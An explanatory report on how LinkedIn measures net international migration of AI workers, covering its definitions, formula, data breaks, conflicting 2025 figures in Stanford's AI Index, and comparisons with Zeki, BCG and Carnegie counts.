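# LinkedIn's data on the international migration of AI workers

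## How LinkedIn turns profile changes into a national migration rate

LinkedIn estimates how many AI workers each country gains or loses through migration in a year by counting members who change the country on their profile. Net AI talent migration is the number of AI workers who arrive in a country minus the number who leave, per 10,000 LinkedIn members in that country.

Official statistics are rarely this specific. Interface's *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (2024), a data brief from a European think tank, explains that European countries measure their labour markets in different ways and tend to include AI workers in the much larger category of science and engineering staff. LinkedIn's members describe their own jobs and skills in roughly the same format everywhere, which makes it possible to compare dozens of countries.

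### The Economic Graph and its outlets

LinkedIn calculates migration rates from its Economic Graph, the name it gives both to its data on members, employers, jobs, skills and schools and to the research programme that uses them. In slides for a European seminar on vocational training, LinkedIn (2017) described the graph as a digital map of the global economy. The site then had about 530 million members. A LinkedIn policy director later told the Aspen Institute that the graph covered more than 660 million people and 30 million employers, 90,000 schools, about 20 million vacancies and 35,000 skills. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts membership at more than 1.3 billion.

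LinkedIn was ranking countries by migration well before it singled out AI workers. Price (2015), in *Data Mining*, reproduced a company blog post that ranked the 20 countries with the most movement in 2014 by arrivals minus departures, as a percentage of each country's membership. The AI rate has the same design, but LinkedIn now expresses it per 10,000 members instead of per hundred because it covers far fewer people.

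The figures reach the public by several routes, one of which began with a three-year partnership between the World Bank and LinkedIn to test whether a private company's data could inform policy. *World Bank Group-LinkedIn Data Insights* (Zhu, Fritzler and Orlowski, 2018) documents the method and its validation. The first phase covered 100 countries with at least 100,000 LinkedIn members each. The World Bank still offers a public dataset on members' migration by country, industry and skill, but the last update extended it only to 2022.

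The two main outlets for LinkedIn's data on AI workers are OECD.AI, the online AI policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the AI Index. OECD.AI publishes charts and a method note, *LinkedIn data*. The AI Index prints the rates in its economy chapter and the method in an appendix. LinkedIn also supplies figures directly to researchers, as it did for Interface's brief, and issues its own reports. One of these, the *Labor Market Report* (2026) from its Economic Graph Research Institute, mixes labour market findings with advice to employers, including recommendations for LinkedIn's own training and career products.

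LinkedIn does the computing in every case. If OECD.AI and the AI Index agree about a country, that is one source appearing twice.

### Counting a move

OECD.AI and Stanford HAI both give the example of a member who changes their profile location from Paris to London. LinkedIn counts this as a migration, with one departure from France and one arrival in the United Kingdom.

LinkedIn counts migration using the location members enter on their profiles, not visas, tax records or employment contracts. Someone who moves to London but leaves "Paris" on their profile is therefore not counted, while someone who changes it to London before moving, in the hope of attracting recruiters there, is. LinkedIn also doesn't use nationality in the count. Interface points out that an AI worker who moves from Germany to India may be an Indian going home or a German taking a job abroad, and the profile location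 doesn't show which.

LinkedIn's 2017 slides describe a slightly different signal, a new position in the member's job history with a different location or employer. This would usually coincide with a change in the profile's location, but a remote worker can join a firm in another country without moving. The later method notes refer only to the profile's location.

### Deciding who is AI talent

LinkedIn then decides whether the person who moved is "AI talent", its label for members who qualify as AI workers through either their listed skills or their job titles.

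A member can qualify through the skills they list on their profile, which LinkedIn matches to a catalogue of more than 42,000 standardised skills. (*2023 LinkedIn data on OECD.AI*, a post that accompanied the 2023 figures, mistakenly describes a similar number, the size of the whole catalogue, as a count of AI skills.) Since 2023 LinkedIn has sorted the AI skills into two groups. AI engineering skills are technical, such as machine learning, computer vision and TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks. AI literacy skills, such as ChatGPT and prompt engineering, involve using finished tools. Only the engineering skills count towards the migration rate.

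A person can also count as an AI worker by holding an AI job. LinkedIn groups job titles into some 16,000 occupations and treats an occupation as an AI job if the work requires AI skills. To judge that, it lists the 50 skills most characteristic of the occupation. It ranks skills by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives more weight to skills that are common within the occupation and less to those that are common everywhere, so the list would include PyTorch rather than Microsoft Word. The share of the 50 that are AI skills is their "penetration" in that occupation, so four AI skills would mean a penetration of 8%.

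Under this test, data scientist, machine learning engineer and computer vision engineer count as AI jobs, but software engineer, data analyst and research assistant do not. The method notes do not give the cut-off percentage, so outsiders cannot work out where LinkedIn drew the line between a data scientist and a data analyst.

The exact rule for combining skills and jobs varies across the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025).

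| Source | Qualifying skills | Qualifying job |
|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI, *LinkedIn data* | None in the definition itself; the paragraph on migration adds members with AI skills | Current AI job |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | AI skills, with no stated minimum | Current AI job |
| Interface, 2024 | At least two AI skills | Current AI job |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | At least two AI skills | Current or past AI job |
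| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | At least two AI engineering skills | Current or past AI job |

Wherever the table shows both skills and a job, either one is enough.

A marketing manager who lists machine learning and no other AI skill is AI talent under the wording of the 2024 AI Index, but not under Interface's wording or that of the 2025 and 2026 editions. A former data scientist who now runs a restaurant and never listed any AI skills is AI talent only under the 2025 and 2026 wording. Under that wording, if he moved from Lisbon to Madrid, he would count as an AI worker migrating to Spain.

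OECD.AI's note differs from the other sources and is not entirely consistent. Its definition requires an AI job, but it also describes AI talent as a more comprehensive measure than AI skills because AI talent also includes people with AI job titles. Its paragraph on migration refers to members with AI skills or AI jobs and matches the AI Index almost word for word, so the migration rate probably counts both groups, and the job-only definition probably applies to some of OECD.AI's other charts. According to the 2023 post, the job-only definition is a better way to find truly skilled people, though it can miss researchers and policymakers who work on AI extensively.

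The boundary between engineering and literacy skills is also less firm than the names suggest. The 2025 appendix calls the two groups mutually exclusive but lists "generative AI" in both. Its engineering list includes neural networks and reinforcement learning, but also "AI strategy", "AI productivity" and "custom GPTs" (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose, often without writing code). A management consultant who adds "AI strategy" and "AI productivity" to a profile meets the two-skill test. According to Stanford HAI, custom GPTs and AI productivity are among the fastest-growing engineering skills in the world.

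### Breaks in the series

OECD.AI notes two changes to the measure. Until 2019, LinkedIn identified AI workers by their skills alone. From 2019 it also included people with AI job titles, and OECD.AI advises caution in comparing migration figures from before and after that year. The current series starts in 2019, so the warning mainly concerns people with older downloads. In 2023, LinkedIn split AI skills into engineering and literacy, and kept only engineering skills for the migration rate.

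Widening or narrowing the definition of an AI worker can change a country's rate even if no more people migrate. A wider definition adds movers to both arrivals and departures. If the newly included people move in the same direction as the rest, the rate moves further from zero, and if they move the other way, it can change sign. A narrower definition does the reverse. Readers cannot tell from the published rate alone how much of a jump comes from migration and how much from relabelling.

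LinkedIn has made other changes that no chart marks as a break. When it created the engineering category, it rewrote the list of skills. Stanford HAI's 2024 appendix records 17 deletions, including data structures, graph theory, the programming languages Lisp and Julia, and Pandas, a library for handling tables of data. Many ordinary programmers list data structures or Pandas, so these deletions probably removed many people with no special connection to AI. LinkedIn also added dozens of skills, including large language models, generative AI and image generation, which would have brought other people in. The minimum of two skills and the inclusion of past jobs appeared in later documents, as the table shows.

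Interface's brief came out in July 2024, a few months after the AI Index had reported those deletions, but it still gives data structures and Pandas as leading AI skills. Interface seems either to have copied an older description or to have received data from LinkedIn that used the older list.

According to the post on the 2023 data, each download is a snapshot, and the underlying AI concepts may change between versions. Comparing two countries within one edition is therefore safer than comparing one country's rate in the 2024 AI Index with its rate in the 2026 edition.

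### The formula

With movers and AI talent settled, the arithmetic is short. LinkedIn takes the AI workers who arrived in country A from country B during the year, subtracts those who went from A to B, and does the same for every other country. The sum is A's net flow. It then divides by all of A's LinkedIn members at the end of the year, whether or not they work in AI, and multiplies by 10,000:

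net AI talent migration = 10,000 × (AI talent arriving − AI talent leaving) ÷ (all LinkedIn members in the country at year's end)

In a hypothetical country with 500,000 LinkedIn members, 300 AI workers arrive during the year and 120 leave. The net flow is 180, and 180 ÷ 500,000 × 10,000 gives a rate of +3.6 per 10,000 members.

Suppose a second invented country has 200 million members and a rate of +0.9. Its rate is a quarter of the small country's, but 0.9 per 10,000 members comes to 18,000 people, a hundred times as many as the small country gained. LinkedIn divides by membership because it varies so much between countries that raw counts would mostly reflect the size of the site's user base. That is a fair reason, but it means the rate cannot show where most AI workers are going.

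The division also means that the same move changes two countries' rates by different amounts. Suppose the small country's 180 extra workers all came from the large one. The small country would record +3.6, and the large country would record −0.009, which would disappear in rounding. The published rates therefore need not add up to zero, even though every worker one country gains has left another.

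Membership growth can also lower the rate, because the denominator is the number of members at year-end. If the small country's membership grows from 500,000 to 600,000 and its net flow stays at 180, its rate falls from 3.6 to 3.0 per 10,000 members. LinkedIn's membership has more than doubled since 2017, so a gradual decline in a country's rate over several years may partly reflect new members joining rather than a change in migration.

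The 2025 and 2026 appendices both illustrate the rate with a value of 1.07 for the United States, but Stanford HAI's 2026 economy chapter gives about 1.2 for 2025. The 1.07 in the 2026 appendix looks like a leftover from the previous edition.

### What dividing by all members does

LinkedIn could have divided by the number of AI workers in the country. The rate would then measure how fast migration enlarges the AI workforce. Because it divides by all members, the rate mixes that growth with something else, the share of members who are AI talent in the first place. LinkedIn calls this share AI talent concentration. The relationship is exact, as long as both figures use the same definition of AI talent:

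net AI talent migration = 10,000 × AI talent concentration × (net arrivals ÷ AI talent in the country)

A country's rate depends on AI talent's share of its LinkedIn members as well as on how much migration enlarges its AI workforce. If migration enlarges the AI workforces of two countries by 5% in a year, but AI talent makes up 2% of LinkedIn members in the first and 0.5% in the second, the first country's rate is four times the second's. The first rate is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10, and the second is 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 2.5.

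The spread in that example is realistic. According to Stanford HAI, AI talent concentration in 2025 was 2.1% in Israel and 1.8% in Singapore, while in Brazil and Mexico it was below 0.5% among men and lower still among women. Countries with a high concentration of AI workers will therefore tend to show large migration rates, positive or negative, while those with a low concentration will show rates near zero almost regardless of how their AI workers move. The growth rate can be recovered by dividing the published rate by 10,000 times the concentration. In the example, 2.5 ÷ (10,000 × 0.005) gives 0.05, or 5%.

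LinkedIn's choice has some merit because growth rates on a small base are volatile. If a country with 200 AI workers attracts 40 more, its AI workforce grows by 20%, and a ranking by growth rate would be full of such countries. Dividing by all members keeps their rates low. It is also a sensible way to measure how much AI expertise migration adds relative to a country's whole professional workforce.

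The rate measures migration relative to a country's LinkedIn members, not its whole workforce. Suppose two countries each have ten million workers and a net gain of 400 AI workers, all of whom use LinkedIn. If 80% of workers in the first country have a profile and 40% in the second do, the first country's rate is 0.5 per 10,000 members and the second's is 1.0. For the same net gain, a country's rate falls as workers in other fields, such as nurses and electricians, join LinkedIn.

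Interface's rates should not go in the same column as the AI Index's until it is clear how they are scaled. The brief covers only January 1 to June 5, 2024, and reports flows between particular pairs of countries as well as net totals. It explains the scale with a value of 18 for moves from India to Germany, meaning 18 AI professionals for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in Germany. That is hard to believe as a measurement. AI talent made up only 1.15% of members in Germany in 2025, so 18 per 10,000 (0.18%) would mean that about a sixth of the country's AI workforce had arrived from India within five months. Perhaps the 18 is only illustrative, or perhaps the true base is narrower than all members, such as 10,000 AI workers.

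### Which countries get a rate

LinkedIn does not publish a rate for every country. OECD.AI's note and the 2024 AI Index appendix both say that LinkedIn's membership must cover at least 40% of a country's labour force and that the country must have at least 10 AI hires in any given month. The 2025 and 2026 appendices set a separate minimum number of moves, so that a handful of people cannot produce a rate. They no longer mention the 40% condition, and they list 48 countries and territories. The migration chart in the 2026 edition has 50 because it adds Bulgaria and Slovakia. Neither the list nor the chart includes China.

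LinkedIn counts arrivals from every country, so a country outside the sample still affects the rates of those inside it. Pakistan, for example, is not in the AI Index's sample, although Interface identifies it as a significant supplier of AI workers to the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Its emigrants count as gains for the countries that receive them, but the published table omits Pakistan's matching loss. Other things being equal, this biases the table towards gains, because countries with too little LinkedIn coverage to be included are more likely to be poorer ones that skilled people leave.

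India is the one declared exception. LinkedIn covers less than 40% of its workforce but includes it because of its growing importance in the world economy. OECD.AI warns that the picture for India may be less complete than for other countries. Most Indian workers are not on LinkedIn, so they are missing from the denominator, while AI workers are probably much better represented because they have more to gain from a profile that foreign recruiters can find. A given number of departures therefore produces a larger negative rate than it would if LinkedIn covered India as thoroughly as the other countries in the sample.

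## Which countries gained and lost AI workers

In 2025, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gained the most AI workers relative to their LinkedIn membership, and Hungary lost the most. The United States also gained AI workers, but at a much lower rate. The exact rates are uncertain because the 2026 AI Index contains two different sets of them for that year.

### Two sets of rates for 2025

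Stanford HAI ranks the 15 countries with the highest 2025 rates in a bar chart. On the next page, 50 small line charts, one per country, show the rate from 2021 to 2025 and give its final value. All the charts use the same unit and source, so the 2025 values should match, but they differ for all 15 countries.

The table gives both values for each country, along with the 2024 rates from the economy chapter of the previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Kariuki, 2025).

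| Country | 2024 | 2025, ranking | 2025, country charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 8.92 | 5.23 | 7.76 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.13 | 4.40 | 6.52 |
| Australia | 1.48 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.02 |
| Switzerland | 3.15 | 1.72 | 2.45 |
| Singapore | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Canada | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| United States | 1.07 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Hong Kong | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.76 |
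| United Kingdom | 0.55 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Austria | 2.09 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Cyprus | 4.67 | 0.62 | 2.93 |
| Denmark | 1.14 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Spain | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Germany | 2.13 | 0.17 | 1.09 |
| Ireland | 2.17 | not in the top 15 | 2.48 |

Australia's value is almost the same in the ranking and the country charts, but Canada's differs widely. Canada is seventh in the ranking, just ahead of the United States, but 30th in the country charts, with a gain close to zero. Cyprus is 12th in the ranking and third in the country charts. Ireland has a rate of 2.48 in the country charts but does not appear in the ranking, where the lowest rate is Germany's 0.17. Ireland must therefore have been below 0.17 in the ranking's data or missing from them. The same is true of nine other countries, including Finland and Lithuania.

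The ranking and the country charts probably count different moves. A scaling error cannot explain the gap between them, because the ranking has lower values for ten of its 15 countries and higher values for the other five (Australia, Canada, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States). A different denominator is also implausible, since Canada's LinkedIn membership would have to be about 17 times smaller to turn 0.07 into 1.23. Stanford HAI may have used two deliveries of LinkedIn data that defined AI talent differently or covered different months. This would fit with the country charts including Bulgaria and Slovakia, which are not in the appendix's list of countries.

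That explanation is a guess, because the appendix describes only one method and doesn't explain the difference. A later copy of the full report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), still contains both sets, and Stanford HAI does not appear to have issued a correction. It posts the raw data behind its charts online, which is a good place to check a single country's rate before citing it.

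### Which set to use

OECD.AI's values match the country charts. *인도는 AI 인재 키워서 뺏기고, 중동은 돈으로 샀다…"韓, ‘인재 수출국’ 전락* (유, 2026), a South Korean news article from November 2026, reported that OECD.AI had Luxembourg at 7.76, the UAE at 6.52 and South Korea at −0.35. The article's rankings also match the charts, with the United States 11th and India and South Korea having the third- and eighth-highest rates of loss. A photo caption in The Irish Times' *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026) puts Ireland fourth in the world, as the country charts do, but names no source.

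The 2024 rates are also weak evidence in favor of the country charts. Across the 15 ranked countries, the 2025 rate differs from the 2024 rate by an average of about 0.75 in the country charts and 1.04 in the ranking. Ireland's rate barely changes in the country charts, but the ranking implies that it collapsed within a year, unless Ireland was missing from the data. Real migration can change abruptly, so this proves little on its own. But OECD.AI publishes the same values as the country charts, so the charts are the better choice. The 2025 rates below come from them unless the text mentions the ranking.

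Stanford HAI's own commentary nevertheless quotes the ranking for Luxembourg and the United States, and The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) takes its rates for the UAE, the United States and the United Kingdom from it. The choice of set can change the comparison between countries. 유 reports that the UAE is attracting AI workers more than seven times as fast as the United States, but the ratio in the ranking is only 3.6.

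### The countries that gained

Some results hold in both sets. Luxembourg ranks first and the UAE second, with the UAE's rate more than double the third-ranked country's. Saudi Arabia is in the top six. All 15 ranked countries also have a net gain in the country charts. The United States gains roughly one AI worker per 10,000 members in both sets, which is a low rate but a large number of people given the size of its membership.

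The order of the countries in the middle depends on which set of figures is used, so two comparisons are not reliable enough to quote. The United States is well ahead of Germany in the ranking but slightly behind it in the country charts. Singapore is ahead of Hong Kong in the ranking, but Hong Kong's rate is almost twice Singapore's in the country charts.

Stanford HAI links Luxembourg's position to efforts by smaller economies to attract AI workers. 유 gives more specific reasons. Amazon has its European headquarters in Luxembourg, where 8.7% of all workers are specialists in information and communications technology. Ireland hosts European bases for Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Gulf states offer high salaries and ample computing power. These explanations are reasonable, but they can't be tested with the migration rates, which don't show who hired the people who moved. In a country as small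 as Luxembourg, a single large employer could shift the national rate.

### The countries that lost

The ranking stops at 15 countries, all with gains, so the losses appear only in the country charts. Nineteen of the 50 countries had a negative rate in 2025. Nine of those were within 0.1 of zero, among them Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Romania. The other ten were:

| Country | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
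| Hungary | −1.15 | −2.74 |
| Slovakia | not in the sample | −1.78 |
| India | −1.55 | −1.28 |
| Bulgaria | not in the sample | −1.04 |
| Israel | −2.10 | −1.01 |
| Estonia | 0.13 | −0.51 |
| Greece | −0.25 | −0.37 |
| South Korea | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| Turkey | −0.49 | −0.30 |
| Italy | −0.10 | −0.21 |

India's rate here comes from a different dataset than the −16.9 that ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported for the same year.

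Kariuki warns that LinkedIn covers a smaller share of the labour force in Hungary, India, Indonesia and South Korea than elsewhere in the sample. Low coverage tends to exaggerate both gains and losses, so the direction of the flow is more reliable than its size. Hungary's −2.74 and India's −1.28 may therefore overstate their losses relative to those of countries such as Israel.

Eastern European countries were split between losses and gains. Hungary, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Estonia lost AI workers, while Lithuania (0.74), Poland (0.49) and the Czech Republic (0.46) gained them. 유 reports that developers in Slovakia earn 24% less than those in Poland, which is consistent with the difference between those two neighbours but would not explain the pattern across the whole region.

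### Changes since 2019

The current series starts in 2019, but each edition of the AI Index prints numbers only for its latest year. Earlier years appear as unlabelled points on a line, so readers can see the general trend since 2019 but can't easily measure it.

In 2024, Kariuki found that rates had been rising in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Luxembourg and falling in Israel, the Netherlands and Canada. The scales of the 2026 country charts give a rough idea of the rates themselves. Luxembourg's scale starts at 4, so its rate has probably not been far below that in any year since 2021. Hungary's runs from 0 down to −4, which implies a net loss, or at best a balance, in every year. Estonia now has a net loss, but its scale reaches 6, so a few years ago it was probably gaining AI workers at one of the highest rates in the sample.

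A comparison of the 2024 and 2025 rates shows which of these trends continued. Because there are two sets for 2025, the safest conclusions are those that hold in both:

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Up in both sets | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Australia, Hong Kong, United Kingdom |
| Down in both sets | Luxembourg, Switzerland, Germany, Austria, Cyprus, Denmark, Spain |
| Up in the ranking, down in the country charts | United States, Canada, Singapore |

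The Gulf states continued to rise. Luxembourg stayed in first place, but its rate fell. Germany's rate fell from 2.13 to 1.09 in the country charts and to 0.17 in the ranking. Canada's rate continued to decline, almost to zero, in the country charts but recovered in the ranking. These data don't show whether the United States became more or less attractive to AI workers in 2025, because its rate either rose or fell by 0.15, depending on which figures are used.

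Hungary's rate of loss more than doubled, Israel's halved, and South Korea's hardly changed. Slovakia and Bulgaria rank high among the countries that lost AI workers, but they are new to the charts, so their rankings do not show that their losses grew.

LinkedIn's hiring data gives some support to Estonia's switch from a small gain to a loss. According to Stanford HAI, AI hiring there fell by 20% in 2025 relative to overall hiring, the steepest drop in the sample. But the two measures don't always move together. Relative AI hiring also fell in Iceland, by 11%, while its net gain of AI workers rose from 0.51 to 0.75.

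These comparisons assume that LinkedIn has not revised its 2024 rates since the 2025 edition, which is hard to check because the 2026 edition gives figures only for 2025. In the 2025 edition, the ranking and the country charts give identical values for all 15 countries. That edition also lists the United States at 1.07 for 2024, which confirms that the 1.07 in the 2026 appendix is left over from the year before. In a chapter on digital skills, the OECD names Luxembourg, Switzerland, Ireland and Germany among the countries that gained AI workers in 2024, and Israel, India and Hungary among those that lost them. The directions match Kariuki's, so the two outlets do not contradict each other about 2024, although the two sets of figures for 2025 do.

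The 2024 edition, which covered 2023, used a different definition of AI talent from the two later editions, so it is a poor starting point for a trend.

### Migration and AI talent concentration

Israel had the highest concentration of AI talent in the sample in 2025, at 2.1% of LinkedIn members, but lost more AI workers than it gained. India had one of the highest rates of loss, even though its concentration of AI talent rose by 120% between 2019 and 2025, second only to the UAE's 121%.

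Concentration measures how many AI workers a country has at a given time, while the migration rate measures one way that number changes over a year. LinkedIn members also become AI talent without moving abroad, by adding AI skills to their profiles or taking their first AI job. If enough do so, concentration rises even as others emigrate.

The two effects differed greatly in size in India. Its concentration of AI workers was 1.01% in 2025, or 101 per 10,000 members. That was 120% higher than in 2019, when it was about 46 per 10,000, so it grew by roughly 9 per 10,000 a year. The net loss to migration in 2025 was 1.28 per 10,000, about one-seventh of that annual growth.

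Some of that growth probably comes from changes in how people describe themselves on their profiles. A programmer who adds "machine learning" and "generative AI" to a profile is then counted as AI talent, whether or not the job has changed. The current definition also keeps counting anyone who has ever held an AI job, so people join the count more easily than they leave it. India's 120% growth is therefore an uncertain measure of how much its expertise has grown.

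In Israel, concentration rose from 1.98% in the 2025 edition to 2.10% in the 2026 edition, a gain of 12 per 10,000 members, against a net migration loss of about 1 per 10,000. Dividing the migration rate by the number of AI workers per 10,000 members shows what share of its AI workforce a country gained or lost through migration:

| Country | AI talent concentration, 2025 | Net AI talent migration, 2025 | Net migration as a share of AI talent |
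|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 1.60% | 7.76 | +4.9% |
| Ireland | 1.31% | 2.48 | +1.9% |
| Singapore | 1.82% | 0.90 | +0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.05% | −0.35 | −0.3% |
| Israel | 2.10% | −1.01 | −0.5% |
| India | 1.01% | −1.28 | −1.3% |

Israel and India have similar migration rates, but India lost more than twice as large a share of its AI workers. Hungary lost an even larger share, about 3%, if its concentration was close to the 0.92% that Kariuki gives for 2024. Although only roughly 0.3% of Brazil's members work in AI, its migration rate of −0.05 means it lost just 0.2% or so of those workers, so migration made little difference there.

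By this measure the UAE overtakes Luxembourg. Stanford HAI puts AI talent concentration in the UAE at 0.72% among men and 0.68% among women, so a net migration rate of 6.52 per 10,000 members enlarged the AI workforce by about 9% in one year. With the ranking's lower rate of 4.40, the increase is 6%. Migration may also account for much of the 121% rise in the UAE's concentration since 2019, because that rise averages about 6 AI workers per 10,000 members a year, close to the net gain from migration in 2025. India's growth, by contrast, came from within the country.

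Stanford HAI's chart shows that concentration grew by at least 75% between 2019 and 2025 in the 15 countries with the fastest growth. The chart does not support Stanford HAI's claim that this was true of every country in the sample, because it omits the remaining countries, where concentration presumably grew more slowly.

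## How the figures compare with other counts of AI migration

LinkedIn's rates depend on what members write on their profiles, and many update them late, leave things out or overstate their skills. Several other organisations count AI workers or their moves, but some use much the same profiles, so their counts are only a partial check on LinkedIn's.

### Errors in profile data

LinkedIn membership is uneven, and the count excludes people without a public profile. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) warns that countries with stronger data protection norms may have fewer public profiles. LinkedIn covers AI workers better than most other workers because they tend to be comfortable online.

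Late profile updates also distort the yearly figures. An engineer who moves in November 2025 but edits their profile in February 2026 shows up in the wrong year. According to Stanford HAI, people are especially slow to update their profiles after a layoff or career break. The latest year is therefore the least complete, and a wave of layoffs could make migration seem to fall more than it did.

Members also list their own skills. Someone applying for jobs abroad has more reason to list machine learning than an equally skilled colleague who is staying, which probably inflates the counts of both arrivals and departures.

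The hardest error to judge involves people who become AI workers after they move. LinkedIn counts members who have AI skills or AI jobs "at time t", but the method notes don't specify whether that means the date of the move or the date LinkedIn extracts the data. Suppose a web developer moves from Bengaluru to Toronto in 2023 and adds two AI skills in 2025. If LinkedIn uses the current profile, it retroactively adds an AI worker to Canada's arrivals for 2023. If it uses the profile at the time of the move, it never counts the developer as an AI arrival, although Canada's AI talent concentration rises in 2025.

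The second rule would disadvantage countries that train many foreign students. A student who arrives in Britain with no AI skills, takes a master's degree in machine learning and goes home would be counted when leaving Britain but not when arriving.

### The 2018 validation

According to the World Bank, the 2018 report by Zhu and colleagues documents the coverage of LinkedIn's data and validates measures of skills, industry employment and talent migration in more than 100 countries. "Talent" here means LinkedIn members in general, not just AI workers.

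Stanford HAI and OECD.AI both cite this work as the origin of their migration data, but it could not have validated the current AI migration rate, because LinkedIn has since changed its definition of AI talent. A close match between LinkedIn's general migration data and official statistics would support using profile locations to detect moves, but it would not show that LinkedIn correctly identifies which movers are AI workers. Few official statistics identify AI workers well enough to test that.

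### Why China is missing

The method notes don't explain China's absence, but the likely reason is low coverage. *LinkedIn data* requires 40% coverage for every country except India, and Interface reports that professional profile sites are much less widely used in China.

The gap may distort other countries' migration rates, though it doesn't show how large China's AI workforce is. A researcher who leaves Beijing for California has a good reason to update a LinkedIn profile, while one who returns to Beijing has less reason. LinkedIn's data would then capture a larger share of moves from China to the United States than of moves in the other direction.

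### Authors and inventors in the AI Index

The research and development chapter of the 2026 AI Index contains a second set of migration figures, from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks people who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. It has identified 658,000 of them in 21 countries, not including China. This group is narrower than LinkedIn's AI talent, since using AI tools or listing AI skills is not enough to be counted.

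Zeki infers each person's moves from the job locations in their career timeline. If the timeline stops, Zeki assumes the person still lives in the last known place. Stanford HAI then reports each country's net flow of authors and inventors. In 2025 this was 26.0 for the United States, −7.1 for Canada and −16.9 for India, the largest net loss among the 21 countries.

The chart labels the values as a 12-month rolling average of people but doesn't give the period over which it counts them. All 21 values for 2025 are whole numbers divided by 12, so the unit is almost certainly people per month, averaged over a year. On that reading, India's unrounded value of −16.92 means it lost a net 203 authors and inventors in 2025, Canada's −7.08 means it lost 85, and the United States' 26.00 means it gained 312.

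India's loss used to be larger. Its chart runs down to −350, while most of the others stop at −40, so India must have been losing more than 40 people a month at some point since 2010.

The best-known claim from these data is that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including a fall of 80% in the last year. This sounds like a count of arrivals, but the chapter charts only net flow. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford HAI's own summary, also puts the claim under the net flow chart. If the percentages refer to net flow, the American figure was about 236 a month in 2017 and 130 in 2024, before dropping to 26 in 2025. The 2017 and 2024 figures are plausible next to the peak of 324.6 in 2022.

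Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals barely change. Suppose 1,000 people arrived in the United States each month in 2017 and 764 left, a net gain of 236. If departures rose to 974 and arrivals stayed the same, the net gain would fall 89%, to 26. The net gain would also fall to 26 if departures stayed at 764 and arrivals fell 21%, to 790. In both cases, the United States would still be gaining people.

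The Next Web (2026) introduced an error by reporting that 80% of the decline since 2017 took place in the last year. Based on the values above, about half of the decline took place in that year.

The steep drop in 2025 may also shrink as people update their profiles. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) described an April 2025 Zeki report in which the American net flow had already reached zero. The AI Index, published a year later, still shows a net gain for 2025, and the 80% fall implies a much larger gain for 2024. Zeki assumed that people stay in their last known place, which misses recent moves and pulls the latest net flow towards zero. The two reports covered different sets of people and countries, so late updates may not fully explain the difference.

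Zeki's forecasts from that spring are another reason for caution. Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) predicted that India would become "a consumer, not a provider" of top AI talent in 2025, but in Zeki's own data for that year, India had the largest net loss.

### BCG's count of people who moved

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) counts every AI worker who changes country, whereas LinkedIn and Zeki report arrivals minus departures. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) estimates that about 315,000 AI workers moved in 2025, 43,000 (12%) fewer than in 2024. BCG tracks 221 million people with at least a bachelor's degree and classes them as AI talent if they list at least one skill from a set that includes large language models, PyTorch and data science. The set also includes Apache Hadoop and MapReduce, older tools for processing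 large datasets, so the count includes some data engineers who do little AI work.

BCG describes its source only as public data from professional social networks. *Global Talent Mobility in 2025*, a Center for Global Development blog post by a BCG partner, reports that the previous edition used data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company that collects profiles from LinkedIn and other sites and tries to correct their biases.

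That previous edition shows how unstable a skill-based count can be. The Swiss business site Marktpuls reproduced the edition's headline figures, which showed AI mobility up by 175,000 people, or 528%. BCG's *Global talent mobility is slowing and shifting* (2025) attributed the jump to a large rise in the number of AI experts worldwide. The count now included people who had added AI skills to their profiles.

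The percentages imply that BCG's earlier estimate for 2024 was about 33,000 AI movers. After revising its method, BCG estimated 358,000 for the same year, nearly 11 times as many. The reported trend also changed from a sixfold rise to a 12% fall, although the two periods overlap by eight months. The 12% fall at least compares two years using the same method, but 315,000 is a rough estimate of how many AI workers migrate.

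BCG updated the tracker in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Global Skilled-Talent Mobility Rebounds 4.3% as Gulf Gains Slow* (2026) reports that AI mobility fell by 1.3% in the year to June 30, 2026, while moves by all highly skilled people rose by 4.3%. The American share of AI arrivals fell by 2.2 percentage points. The periods and methods differ again, so the 1.3% fall is not evidence that the earlier 12% decline has slowed.

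The update also reports a slowdown in the Gulf, where LinkedIn's rates for 2025 were among the highest in the world. The region gained a net 57,000 highly skilled people in all fields between January and August 2026, down from 109,000 a year earlier.

### Elite researchers in the United States and China

China does appear in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 study from the China centre of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The study samples more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI research conference. It treats the country of each person's undergraduate degree as their country of origin and compares it with the country where they now work.

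In 2025, 41% of these researchers worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57% to 69% over the same period. The exact size of these changes is uncertain because the earlier edition used a much smaller random sample. But a 14-point rise in China's share is hard to attribute to sampling alone.

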